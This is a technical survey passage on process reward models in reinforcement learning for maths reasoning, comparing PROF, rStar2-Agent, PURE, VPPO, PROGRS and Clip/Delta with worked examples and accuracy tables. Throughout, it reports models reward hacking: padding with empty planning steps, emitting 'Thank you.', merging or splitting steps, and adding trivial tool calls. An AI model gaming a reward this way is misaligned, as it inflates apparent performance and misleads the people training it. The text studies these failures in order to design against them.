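Outcome rewards alone would not prevent this drift. In a controlled experiment, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* started a model with equal probabilities for several correct responses. GRPO amplified whichever one happened to be over-represented in the samples, until the model converged on an arbitrary one. With PROF, the result should be less arbitrary, because in every round the filter over-represents the responses that the PRM scores higher.

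The drift can also lower accuracy, so PROF fails the optimum test. For example, 30 of 50 responses in the earlier terse style might be correct, compared with 25 of 50 in the elaborate style, with the elaborate ones always having higher process scores. If PROF-BOTH keeps 25 correct and 25 incorrect responses, the correct ones are all elaborate, while the incorrect ones are 20 terse and 5 elaborate. With advantages of +1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones, the elaborate style gets a total advantage of 25 − 5 = +20 and the terse style gets −20. PROF-POS also favours the elaborate style, but by about 11 instead of 20.

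Two experiments by Ye and colleagues show the same influence in practice. In one, they kept m at 4 and raised n from 4 to 16. Accuracy rose and then fell, and the decline began later for PROF-POS than for PROF-BOTH. They attribute the decline partly to reward hacking. Sampling more responses while keeping the same number makes the selection much stricter. If 8 of 16 responses are correct and PROF keeps two of them, the two chances calculated above become 44% and about 0.1%.

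In the other experiment, they ranked responses by number of steps instead of process score. The number of steps rose sharply during training and then suddenly dropped. Average accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 49.9% for ordinary GRPO. The reward was still correctness alone, so a bad filter can harm training even if the reward doesn't change.

### Accuracy and ablations

The table gives average accuracy on the same five mathematics benchmarks as in the Blend comparison.

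| Starting model | Outcome reward only | PROF-BOTH | PROF-POS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 22.7% | 25.4% |

The smallest Qwen model provides the clearest evidence, since both versions of PROF improved its accuracy on all five benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most of PROF-BOTH's gain came from the 2023 AMC, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Accuracy fell from 20.6% to 17.5% on the 2024 AIME, and the gain averaged only 0.6 points over the four benchmarks other than AMC. PROF also sampled eight responses per prompt while the baseline sampled four, so each training step required more computation.

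With the LLaMA model, PROF-BOTH did worse than outcome rewards alone and PROF-POS did better. PROF-POS relies less on the Qwen-trained PRM because it never uses the PRM's scores to select which wrong answers to penalize.

A weaker scorer did little harm to Qwen models' performance. With the smaller Skywork PRM (1.5 billion parameters), the larger Qwen model reached 50.5% under PROF-BOTH and 51.0% under PROF-POS, both still above GRPO.

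Sampling eight responses instead of four also makes a group more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, which could raise accuracy even without the PRM. To check this, Ye and colleagues chose at random among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones. This did only slightly better than GRPO, so most of PROF's gain seems to come from the scores. Using the scores only on incorrect responses helped less than using them on correct ones.

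Ranking all the responses together gave the worst results of the selection methods compared, even after Ye and colleagues subtracted the batch's mean from the step scores. Many incorrect responses contain sound steps that raise their average score, so a joint ranking treats these responses as inconsistent with their outcome and removes too many of them. Filtering this way changed the average outcome reward by more than 2 percentage points. Ranking correct and incorrect responses separately prevents this, because each incorrect response is ranked only against other incorrect ones.

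Other changes to the 7-billion-parameter run mattered less. Ranking by the mean step score gave 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for the lowest score and 50.6% for the sum. Keeping the original proportion of correct responses instead of balancing it also gave 50.6%. But the evidence for balancing is uncertain because that run's results match those of PROF-POS on four benchmarks and differ by exactly one point on the fifth, so the paper may list one run twice.

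PROF also works with RAFT++, an algorithm that trains only on correct responses. RAFT++ averaged 35.3% with four responses per prompt and 37.8% with eight. Sampling eight and using PROF to select four gave 39.3%. The gain must come from selecting better correct responses, since RAFT++ ignores incorrect ones.

### Filtering with rules instead of a PRM

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) filters in a similar way without a learned score. It trains a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. When a 32-billion-parameter model was trained with outcome rewards alone, about 15% of the tool calls in its correct solutions still contained errors late in training. The paper rejects step rewards and penalties for tool errors as complicated to tune and prone to reward hacking.

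Its method, GRPO-RoC, samples twice as many responses as it needs and keeps half of the correct ones and half of the incorrect ones. It picks the incorrect ones at random to preserve the variety of mistakes that the model learns from. It also picks the correct ones at random, but favors those with lower penalties. The penalty is the share of tool calls that failed plus a term for format violations. Correct responses with high penalties are therefore sometimes kept, whereas PROF always removes the lowest-ranked correct responses when there are enough correct ones.

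GRPO-RoC steadily reduced tool errors in correct solutions, improved accuracy, and shortened responses. A fixed rule doesn't give fluent prose a higher score, but a model could still exploit it. A solution with 2 failed calls out of 4 has an error share of 0.5, and adding 16 trivial calls that succeed would lower the share to 0.1.

### How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

The case for filtering correct responses depends on how many of them are flawed. Ye and colleagues found flaws in 26.28% of the correct responses from a base model before reinforcement learning, and their filter, PROF, removed 65.88% of these. If PROF drops half of all correct responses, it is less selective than this figure suggests, because choosing at random would already remove half of the flawed ones. Under that assumption, PROF lowers the flawed share of correct responses from 26% to about 18% and discards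 about 44% of the sound ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 8% of correct test responses flawed after GRPO training and 6% after PROF training. The base model's rate was 26%, so most of the improvement came with GRPO's outcome rewards alone, although the base model may have been measured on different problems.

Ye and colleagues also compared the two models' solutions to problems that both had solved, sampling eight completions from each step. Completions from PROF's steps reached the right answer more often, by between 9.2% on MATH-500 and 37.4% on MinervaMath. As with the labels in *Math-Shepherd*, a higher rate does not prove that the steps are valid.

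Other estimates vary widely. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found flaws in 20% to 40% of correct responses from three models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math problems with outcome rewards, the share stayed near 30% even as accuracy rose. They measured the share with a different judge, Qwen3-32B. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, reports that right answers and invalid reasoning almost never occur together on MATH-500. It argues that mathematics has too many possible answers for bad reasoning to reach the right one.

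That argument relies on the assumption that a model without a valid derivation has to guess. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found evidence that it can sometimes recall the answer instead. They sorted 131 flaws in correct solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another 21 cases, which they call miracle steps, the right expression appeared with no derivation. When the model had to answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The difference suggests memorization but does not prove it.

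The types also help explain why estimates differ, since a strict judge counts a missing check for x = 0 as a flaw and a lenient one may not. Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 and found flawed reasoning behind 14% (GPT-5) to 48% (o4-mini) of their correct answers. These rates are not typical, because the test used 32 problems on which a weaker model's correct answers had all come from flawed reasoning.

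### Does correctness alone reward lucky answers?

An outcome reward gives a lucky answer the same advantage as a sound one, but it does not necessarily make unsound reasoning more common. Suppose that half of a model's responses use sound reasoning and are correct 90% of the time, and the other half use unsound reasoning and are correct 20% of the time. In a large group, correct responses get an advantage of +0.90 and incorrect ones −1.11. Sound reasoning averages +0.70 and unsound reasoning −0.70, so training discourages unsound reasoning even though it rewards the correct answers reached that way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues for this view, and the fall from 26% to 8% under GRPO is consistent with it.

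The protection disappears when unsound reasoning succeeds about as often as sound reasoning. This can happen when the model recalls the answer or guesses from a few possible answers. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that pure guessing on a question with four options gets 4 of 16 responses right on average. If only one of the 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87, whether the model reasoned or guessed. The paper classifies about 56% of the problems in a standard MATH training set as having a limited range of answers, although a random guess at an integer between −10 and 10 succeeds less than 5% of the time.

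SignBalance is meant to reduce the influence of lucky guesses by giving every correct response the same advantage, regardless of how rare it is. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks with limited answer sets rose from 38.5% under GRPO to 43.1%. On four benchmarks with open answers, it barely changed, from 30.0% to 30.1%. Lucky guesses therefore seem to matter mainly when there are few possible answers.

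### Penalizing flawed correct responses instead of dropping them

A reward can make a response with a correct answer but flawed reasoning less likely, whereas a filter can only exclude it from training. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, includes an experiment that rewarded a response only when a language model judged both its answer and its reasoning correct. Qwen3-8B-Base reached an average accuracy of 41.7%, compared with 37.1% when the same judge checked only the answer. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 47.1%, compared with 43.2%.

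Penalizing every flawed correct response may be too harsh early in training. When Ding and colleagues treated these responses as wrong, final accuracy on AIME 2024 improved, but the gains came more slowly at first. Their method, FAPO, therefore assigns a reward of 1 to a sound correct response, 0 to a flawed correct one and −1 to a wrong one, then standardizes the rewards within the group. A flawed correct response gets a positive advantage when wrong responses outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage in the opposite case.

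| Group of 8 | Sound | Flawed correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed correct, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed correct, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

PROF does something similar without a penalty. It keeps correct responses with flawed reasoning when few responses are correct, and can drop them when more are. FAPO reduced the share of these flawed responses and raised accuracy on both AIME sets and GPQA-Diamond at nearly every checkpoint.

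Both approaches need a scorer that can recognize when a correct answer was reached through flawed reasoning, and ordinary PRMs are poor at this. Ding and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger relative of PROF's scorer, caught most flawed responses but also rejected many sound ones. Models that flagged too many responses often did so over minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. Mang and colleagues compared scorers by F1, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of flags that are correct. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 0.38, while a model that graded each solution against a rubric written for that problem scored 0.69. An unreliable scorer does less damage as a filter than as a penalty, because mistakenly filtering out a good response wastes it, while penalizing it trains the model to avoid such responses.

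*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) samples several continuations from a response's reasoning and replaces the response's reward with the share that reach the right answer, so it needs no scorer. If a response guesses the right answer but only one of four continuations reaches it, the response's reward falls from 1 to 0.25. A wrong answer after promising reasoning can get a positive advantage under this reward, so the method replaces any such response with one of its correct continuations before training to avoid reinforcing wrong answers. The method roughly doubles the compute spent on sampling, and it can't detect a recalled answer that the model reaches every time, regardless of the reasoning before it.

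## Combining step scores: sums, means, minimums and first errors

PROF worked about equally well whether it ranked responses by the mean, minimum or sum of their step scores. The choice matters much more when the combined score is used as a reward, because it determines which changes to a solution raise the reward.

Take a solution with ten steps, of which nine score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, and another with four steps that all score 0.8.

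| Rule | Ten steps, one low | Four steps at 0.8 | An easy way to raise the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.2 | 3.2 | Add any step with a positive score |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.80 | Add steps that score above the mean |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.8 | Leave out the riskiest step |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.41 | Write fewer steps |

If the score of 0.1 marks a real error, the sum and the mean rank the flawed solution higher. But PRMs also give low scores to some sound steps, and one such mistake is enough to make the minimum or the product low. Suppose a PRM does this to 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. A flawless solution then has a 40% chance of at least one low score if it has 10 steps and an 87% chance if it has 40. The minimum therefore tends to favour short solutions even when the long ones are right.

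### Why summed scores encourage filler

Reinforcement learning usually values an action by the sum of the rewards from that point on. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, replaces it with the lowest score from that point on. This makes training consistent with how researchers already often use the minimum when a PRM picks the best of several finished solutions.

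An example from their training runs shows the difference. For a problem about rotating a complex number, the model wrote three steps that planned the solution and six that carried it out. The PRM in this experiment gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The last column applies PURE's formula, explained below, with the setting used in the main experiments.

| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | PURE, T = 1 | PURE, T = 0.1 |
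|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely. The model can then raise its reward by planning without ever solving the problem. In one such response, it gave seven steps of advice on simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculated its value.

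### How PURE approximates the minimum

If step w has the lowest score, PURE aims to give every step up to w that score as its value, and every later step a value of zero. It does this by changing the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

new score of step i = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(−rⱼ/T) over all steps j)

The code then adds up the new scores as usual. The total is a weighted average of the original scores in which lower scores count more, so it lies between the minimum and the mean. The temperature T controls how close the total is to the minimum. At T = 0.1, the ten-step solution gets a total of 0.10 and the four-step one gets 0.80. At T = 1, the totals are nearly the same, at 0.74 and 0.80.

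Filler steps add almost nothing to PURE's total. Adding ten steps that each score 0.95 to the ten-step solution would raise its sum from 8.2 to 17.7, but would raise PURE's total at T = 0.1 only from 0.102 to 0.104.

The approximation is less accurate when scores tie. The four steps that score 0.8 each get a new score of 0.2, so their values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, even though the PRM rated them equally.

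PURE can also use the verifier. For each response with a checked answer, it takes the outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other responses in the group, then adds the process term. Nothing limits the process term, so PURE can fail the order test. In a group of 8, the outcome parts of a correct and an incorrect response differ by 8/7, or about 1.14. If the lowest step score is −0.7 in the correct response and +0.6 in the incorrect one, the process parts differ by about 1.3 in the other direction, so the opening of the incorrect response gets the higher advantage.

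### Experiments with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K and used about 8,000 MATH problems for reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, MinervaMath, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Training signal | Problems with checked answers | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 39.5% | 37.5% |
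| Outcome reward only | 8,000 | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PURE, process scores only | 0 | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PURE with some outcome rewards | 800 | 53.3% | 46.0% |

With sums, training collapsed by step 25, whether or not some problems had checked answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below that of the untrained model. With minimums, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps in both cases, and it needed only about 30% as many steps as training with outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

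The 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for each of the other two training signals, a difference of nine problems out of 40. On the other four benchmarks, the three signals gave nearly the same average. The results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence for combining the signals. It averaged 47.6% with both signals and 43.8% with outcome rewards alone, and using both gave higher accuracy on every benchmark except AIME 2024, where the scores were equal.

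Without checked answers, using the minimum only delayed reward hacking. At training step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so the score cannot reflect that no solution follows. The 49.3% does not reflect this collapse, because Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. The conference version of *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy achieved with process scores alone as similar to that achieved with verifiable rewards.

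The choice of baseline gave the model another way to exploit the score. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step reward of the other responses from every step. If that average is 0.1, a response with 2 steps loses 0.2 and one with 10 steps loses 1.0, even when their totals before subtraction are equal. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines and its whole solution counted as one step. Subtracting a baseline from each token's total instead, regardless of the number of steps, avoided this.

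PURE's training could still collapse when process rewards were weighted more heavily, even if some problems also had verified final-answer rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Long, highly repetitive responses had started to appear among those the verifier accepted four steps earlier. Giving these responses a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition check missed.

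The evidence for T = 0.1 is weak. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.1 averaged 45.6%, while 0.01 and 1 both averaged 42.8%. The row for T = 0.1 is supposed to include outcome rewards, but its five results are identical to those reported elsewhere for process scores alone, so the comparison may mix two kinds of training.

### What VeriGate's invariance proof covers

VeriGate keeps the sum over future steps but uses it only when every response in a group is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues argue that standardizing these sums makes them harder to exploit, and they prove that shifting and rescaling every sum in the group in the same way does not change the advantages.

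The proof is short. Let c be the sum for a step, and replace every c with ac + b, where a is positive. The group's mean becomes a × mean + b, and its standard deviation becomes a × (standard deviation). The new advantage is therefore

(ac + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = (c − mean) / (standard deviation)

which is the old one.

This result applies to the sums, not to the PRM's step scores. If the PRM scores every step 0.1 too high, the sum for a step with two steps left, counting itself, rises by 0.2, while the sum for a step with ten left rises by 1.0. Because the sums shift by different amounts, the advantages change. In the earlier example of two three-step responses, adding 0.1 to every score raises the advantage of response B's opening step from +0.22 to +0.35. Averaging each response's scores before standardizing would cancel this error.

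Response length matters even when the PRM gives every step the same score. Suppose a group has two wrong responses, one with two steps and one with four, and every step scores 0.5.

| Response | Quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Sum from this step on | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Two steps | Advantage | −0.16 | −1.09 | – | – |
| Four steps | Sum from this step on | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
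| Four steps | Advantage | +1.72 | +0.78 | −0.16 | −1.09 |

The longer response gets an average advantage of +0.31 per step and the shorter one −0.62. Early steps get higher advantages than late ones. The advantages would be the same if every step scored 0.9, or if every step scored 0.1, because rescaling cancels. The advantages depend only on the number of steps left.

The proof also requires the same shift and rescaling for every response in the group. A phrase or format that the PRM overrates usually appears in only a few responses at first, so training makes it more common. Training stops favoring it only once every response uses it to the same degree.

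Despite this, future sums added 3.2 points on MATH-500 in Agrawal and colleagues' ablation. A later step can show that an earlier one was unproductive, and the sum passes that information back to the earlier step. Dividing each sum by the number of steps left would keep this benefit and remove the effect of length in the example above. Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next would also stop equal scores from accumulating.

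### PROGRS's penalty for unstable scores

PROGRS uses a mean but lowers it where the scores of neighbouring steps vary sharply. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues divide each response into windows of three steps, with no overlap. For a window with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

window score = 0.4μ + 0.6μ × exp(−2σ/μ)

The process score of the response is the average of its window scores.

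If a window's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.283. The exponential factor is exp(−0.81) = 0.45, so the window score is 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.47. Three steps that each score 0.7 have the same mean but no variation, so their window score stays at 0.70.

The penalty reverses the ranking in the opening example. If the low score falls among the first nine steps, the ten-step solution's process score drops from 0.82 to 0.77, below the four-step solution's 0.80. If the low score comes last, it drops to 0.70, because the tenth step forms a window by itself and counts as much as three earlier steps combined.

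The formula has some odd effects:

- **A better step can lower the score.** If three steps each score 0.3, the window scores 0.30. Raising one of them to 0.5 lowers the window score to 0.28.
- **Recovery costs as much as failure.** Scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 get the same penalty as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.
- **The position of a drop matters.** Three steps at 0.9 followed by three at 0.3 get no penalty, because the drop falls between two windows.

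A model could therefore raise its score by writing steps that the PRM rates evenly, even if none is especially good.

The penalty still helped in the experiments. Removing it but keeping centering lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8% on MATH-500, from 59.0% to 50.5% on AMC 2023, and by 1 to 3 points on the other four benchmarks. Averaged over all six, the penalty added 3.1 points, nearly as much as centering did, although almost half of that gain came from AMC's 40 problems. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did not compare the penalty with a plain minimum, which also responds to a single low score but never falls when a step improves.

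### Penalizing only from the first error

PURE's minimum has a drawback. In the nine-step example at T = 0.1, it gives the four sound opening steps the same −0.66 as the first wrong one. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which treats the steps before the first error differently from those after it.

VPPO uses the PRM only on incorrect responses, and only to find the first step that scores below 0.8. It then gives each token a value:

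- 1 if the response is correct
- α, set to 0.5, if the response is incorrect and the token belongs to the rewarded part before the first error
- 0 for all other tokens of an incorrect response

VPPO computes the advantage by subtracting a baseline, without dividing by the standard deviation. To get the baseline, it averages the token values within each response, then averages those results over the group.

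Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct, and the rewarded part makes up 40% of each incorrect one. An incorrect response then has an average value of 0.2, and the baseline is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.2)/8 = 0.4.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Correct response | Incorrect, rewarded part | Incorrect, remaining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 4 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 |

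VPPO passes the order test because every token of a correct response gets a higher advantage than any token of an incorrect one. It fails the sign test by design, since the opening of a wrong solution can get a positive advantage. When many responses are correct, the baseline exceeds 0.5 and even the sound opening of a wrong solution gets a small penalty. For a stronger starting model, Liu and colleagues replace that penalty with zero.

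VPPO also fails the optimum test, because an incorrect response receives 0.5 for any rewarded opening, however short. A policy that is right half the time and starts every incorrect response with a rewarded opening averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, more than the 0.60 for a policy that is right 60% of the time but has no rewarded opening in its incorrect responses.

Wrong solutions often begin correctly. Among 3,000 incorrect responses from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 full solutions to each of 30 AIME problems. On eight problems, all 32 failed, but at least one continuation from the correct opening of a failed solution succeeded. This test gave the openings an advantage, however, because the model wrote 32 continuations of each one, or up to 1,024 per problem.

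Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which a solution has H steps with two options at each, and only one sequence of choices is right. They prove that learning from the final answer alone takes at least on the order of 2ᴴ/H samples, while rewarding the steps before the first error takes on the order of H. For 20 steps, that is roughly 50,000 samples compared with 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the PRM always finds the first error.

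Real PRMs do not. On 1,700 incorrect solutions with human labels from ProcessBench, a test of error detection, the 0.8 threshold gave these results:

| First error according to the PRM | Share of solutions |
|---|---|
| The right step | 63.2% |
| Too early | 25.0% |
| Too late | 7.3% |
| No error found | 4.5% |

Flagging the error too late is the only one of these mistakes that rewards a wrong step. If the PRM flags a step too early, some sound steps lose their reward, but ordinary GRPO would have penalized the entire response. If the PRM finds no error, VPPO rewards no part of the response. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM would have flagged the error too late twice as often, in 14.6% of cases.

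Using a threshold also limits what a model can gain from inflated scores, since 0.81 and 0.99 count the same. But a model can still earn more reward by splitting its work into smaller steps. Suppose a 100-token step contains an error in its last 20 tokens. It earns nothing as one step, but if the model splits it into five steps of 20 tokens, the first four earn a reward. When VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, the model began to do this, and in one example it used 26 steps for a problem that another version solved in four.

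Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the sound opening. If that part is 60 tokens long, splitting the step in the example gains a reward for only 20 tokens instead of 80. They tried several lengths for the unrewarded part with Qwen3-4B-Base and measured average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% |
| VPPO, no cut | 34.4% |
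| VPPO, cut of 10% of the response | 34.5% |
| VPPO, cut of 200 tokens | 34.9% |
| VPPO, cut as long as the prompt | 35.4% |

There is no obvious reason why the prompt's length should be the right cut, and Liu and colleagues say it may not be best in general.

They compared the last version with other ways of using the PRM's scores. "Blend" is the weighted average of the outcome and the mean step score, with b = 0.8.

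| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Blend | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Blend did worse than GRPO with all three models, as it did for Ye and colleagues. The fairest baseline for VPPO is the method in the second row, which also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. VPPO beat it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three-quarters of the gain came from one small test, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

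Rewarding the best successes seemed to reduce the variety of solutions in SCOPE-RL and BSR, but VPPO did not reduce it. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the smaller base model solved 53.4% of problems at least once under VPPO, compared with 49.9% under GRPO. The larger model solved 59.9%, compared with 53.3%. Rewarding sound early steps may preserve approaches that GRPO would discard after a late mistake.

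The size of the reward matters only when it is close to the reward for a correct answer. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base was between 35.3% and 35.4% with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.9, accuracy fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's.

### Step scores as token weights

All the rules above turn step scores into rewards. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, use step scores only to divide a response's advantage among its steps. They train an agent to repair C and C++ code that fails to compile. A response earns 0 if the code still doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles but doesn't fix the problem properly, and 1 if a language model judges the repair equivalent to a developer's. GRPO computes each response's advantage from these rewards alone.

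If the code compiles, the judge also scores each step between 0 and 1. This includes responses that compile but contain a wrong repair. Let s be a step's score and s̄ the response's average, weighted by the number of tokens in each step. The weight of the step's tokens is

positive advantage: weight = s/s̄

negative advantage: weight = c × max(2 − s/s̄, 0.1)

The constant c makes the weights average 1 over the response's tokens. Suppose a response has three equally long steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

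| Advantage of the response | Step at 0.9 | Step at 0.6 | Step at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

No weight is negative, so a step score can never reverse the direction that the outcome reward sets. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the scores have no effect. The weights always average 1, so extra steps cannot raise a response's total. This also means that the weights leave each response's average advantage unchanged, unlike Mosaic's factors for whole attempts.

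The scores can still make training favour steps that the judge scores highly, even if those steps do not help. Suppose one kind of step scores 0.9 and another scores 0.3, and each appears equally often in responses with advantages of +1 and −1, so neither affects success. Under GRPO, the pushes on each kind cancel. With the weights in the table, the average push is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = +0.5 on the high-scoring kind and −0.5 on the low-scoring kind.

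Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 1,110 repair tasks and tested it on 400 others. Starting from the same partly trained model, they continued training with and without the step weights.

| Measure | Without step weights | With step weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and fixes the problem | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| Compiles | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Average number of steps | 23.5 | 17.0 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to 20 tasks. The same language model scored the steps in training and judged the repairs in testing, so part of the gain could reflect its biases. However, more of the repairs also compiled, which does not depend on the model's judgment. The drop in steps is consistent with the judge's instructions to mark down repeated inspection of the same files.

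Li and colleagues did not test adding the same step scores to the reward. Their results therefore show that the scores carried useful information, but not that weighting tokens is a better way to use that information than the other rules.

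## Rewarding the change in score from one step to the next

PURE discourages filler by replacing the sum of step scores with their minimum. Another method keeps the sum but adds up the changes in score from one step to the next. If a solution's score goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.6, the changes are +0.2 and −0.1. They sum to +0.1, which is the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel out.

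### Repeating trivial steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented the problem with sums in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, before most of the methods above existed. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding the sum of all step scores to an outcome reward with a weight of 5. They trained their PRM on labels generated with *Math-Shepherd*'s sampling method.

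The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", without any calculation. These steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps contained only a word or an emoji and scored as little as 0.12, but they still added to the total. The total reached 146.42, compared with the 5 added for a correct answer.

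Two common remedies for long responses did not reliably prevent this. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, all three kinds of padding could still raise the total. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

### Clip and Delta

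Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

reward of step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

Here rₖ is the PRM's score for step k. A step that scores above η adds nothing to the reward, and a step that scores below η gets a penalty equal to the difference. The total is the outcome reward minus all the penalties, so extra steps can never raise it.

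Delta subtracts the next step's score:

reward of step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the verifier already judges the answer. In a solution with K steps, the process rewards add up to

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_K−2 − r_K−1) + r_K−1 = r₁

The total is the outcome reward plus the score of the first step alone. The table applies both rules to the earlier ten-step solution, with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1. It assumes that the first step scores 0.9 and that the filler comes later.

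| Rule | Original solution | With ten filler steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.7 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Delta still gives the model an incentive to write filler. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onwards, which under Delta add up to the step's own score plus the outcome reward. A harmless filler step that scores 0.95 therefore gets 0.95 more credit than ending the solution at the same point. This incentive isn't visible in the solution's total reward, because Delta subtracts the filler's score from the reward for the previous step. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because Clip sets the score of any filler step above η to zero.

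Delta also fails the optimum test. Suppose the terse style is correct 60% of the time and its first steps score 0.2, while the elaborate style is correct 50% of the time and its first steps score 0.9. With a weight of 5 on the outcome, the terse style earns 5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.2 on average, and the elaborate style earns more, 5 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 3.4, even though it is correct less often.

The next table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

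| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome and learned outcome score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome and raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Outcome and standardized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Outcome and standardized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
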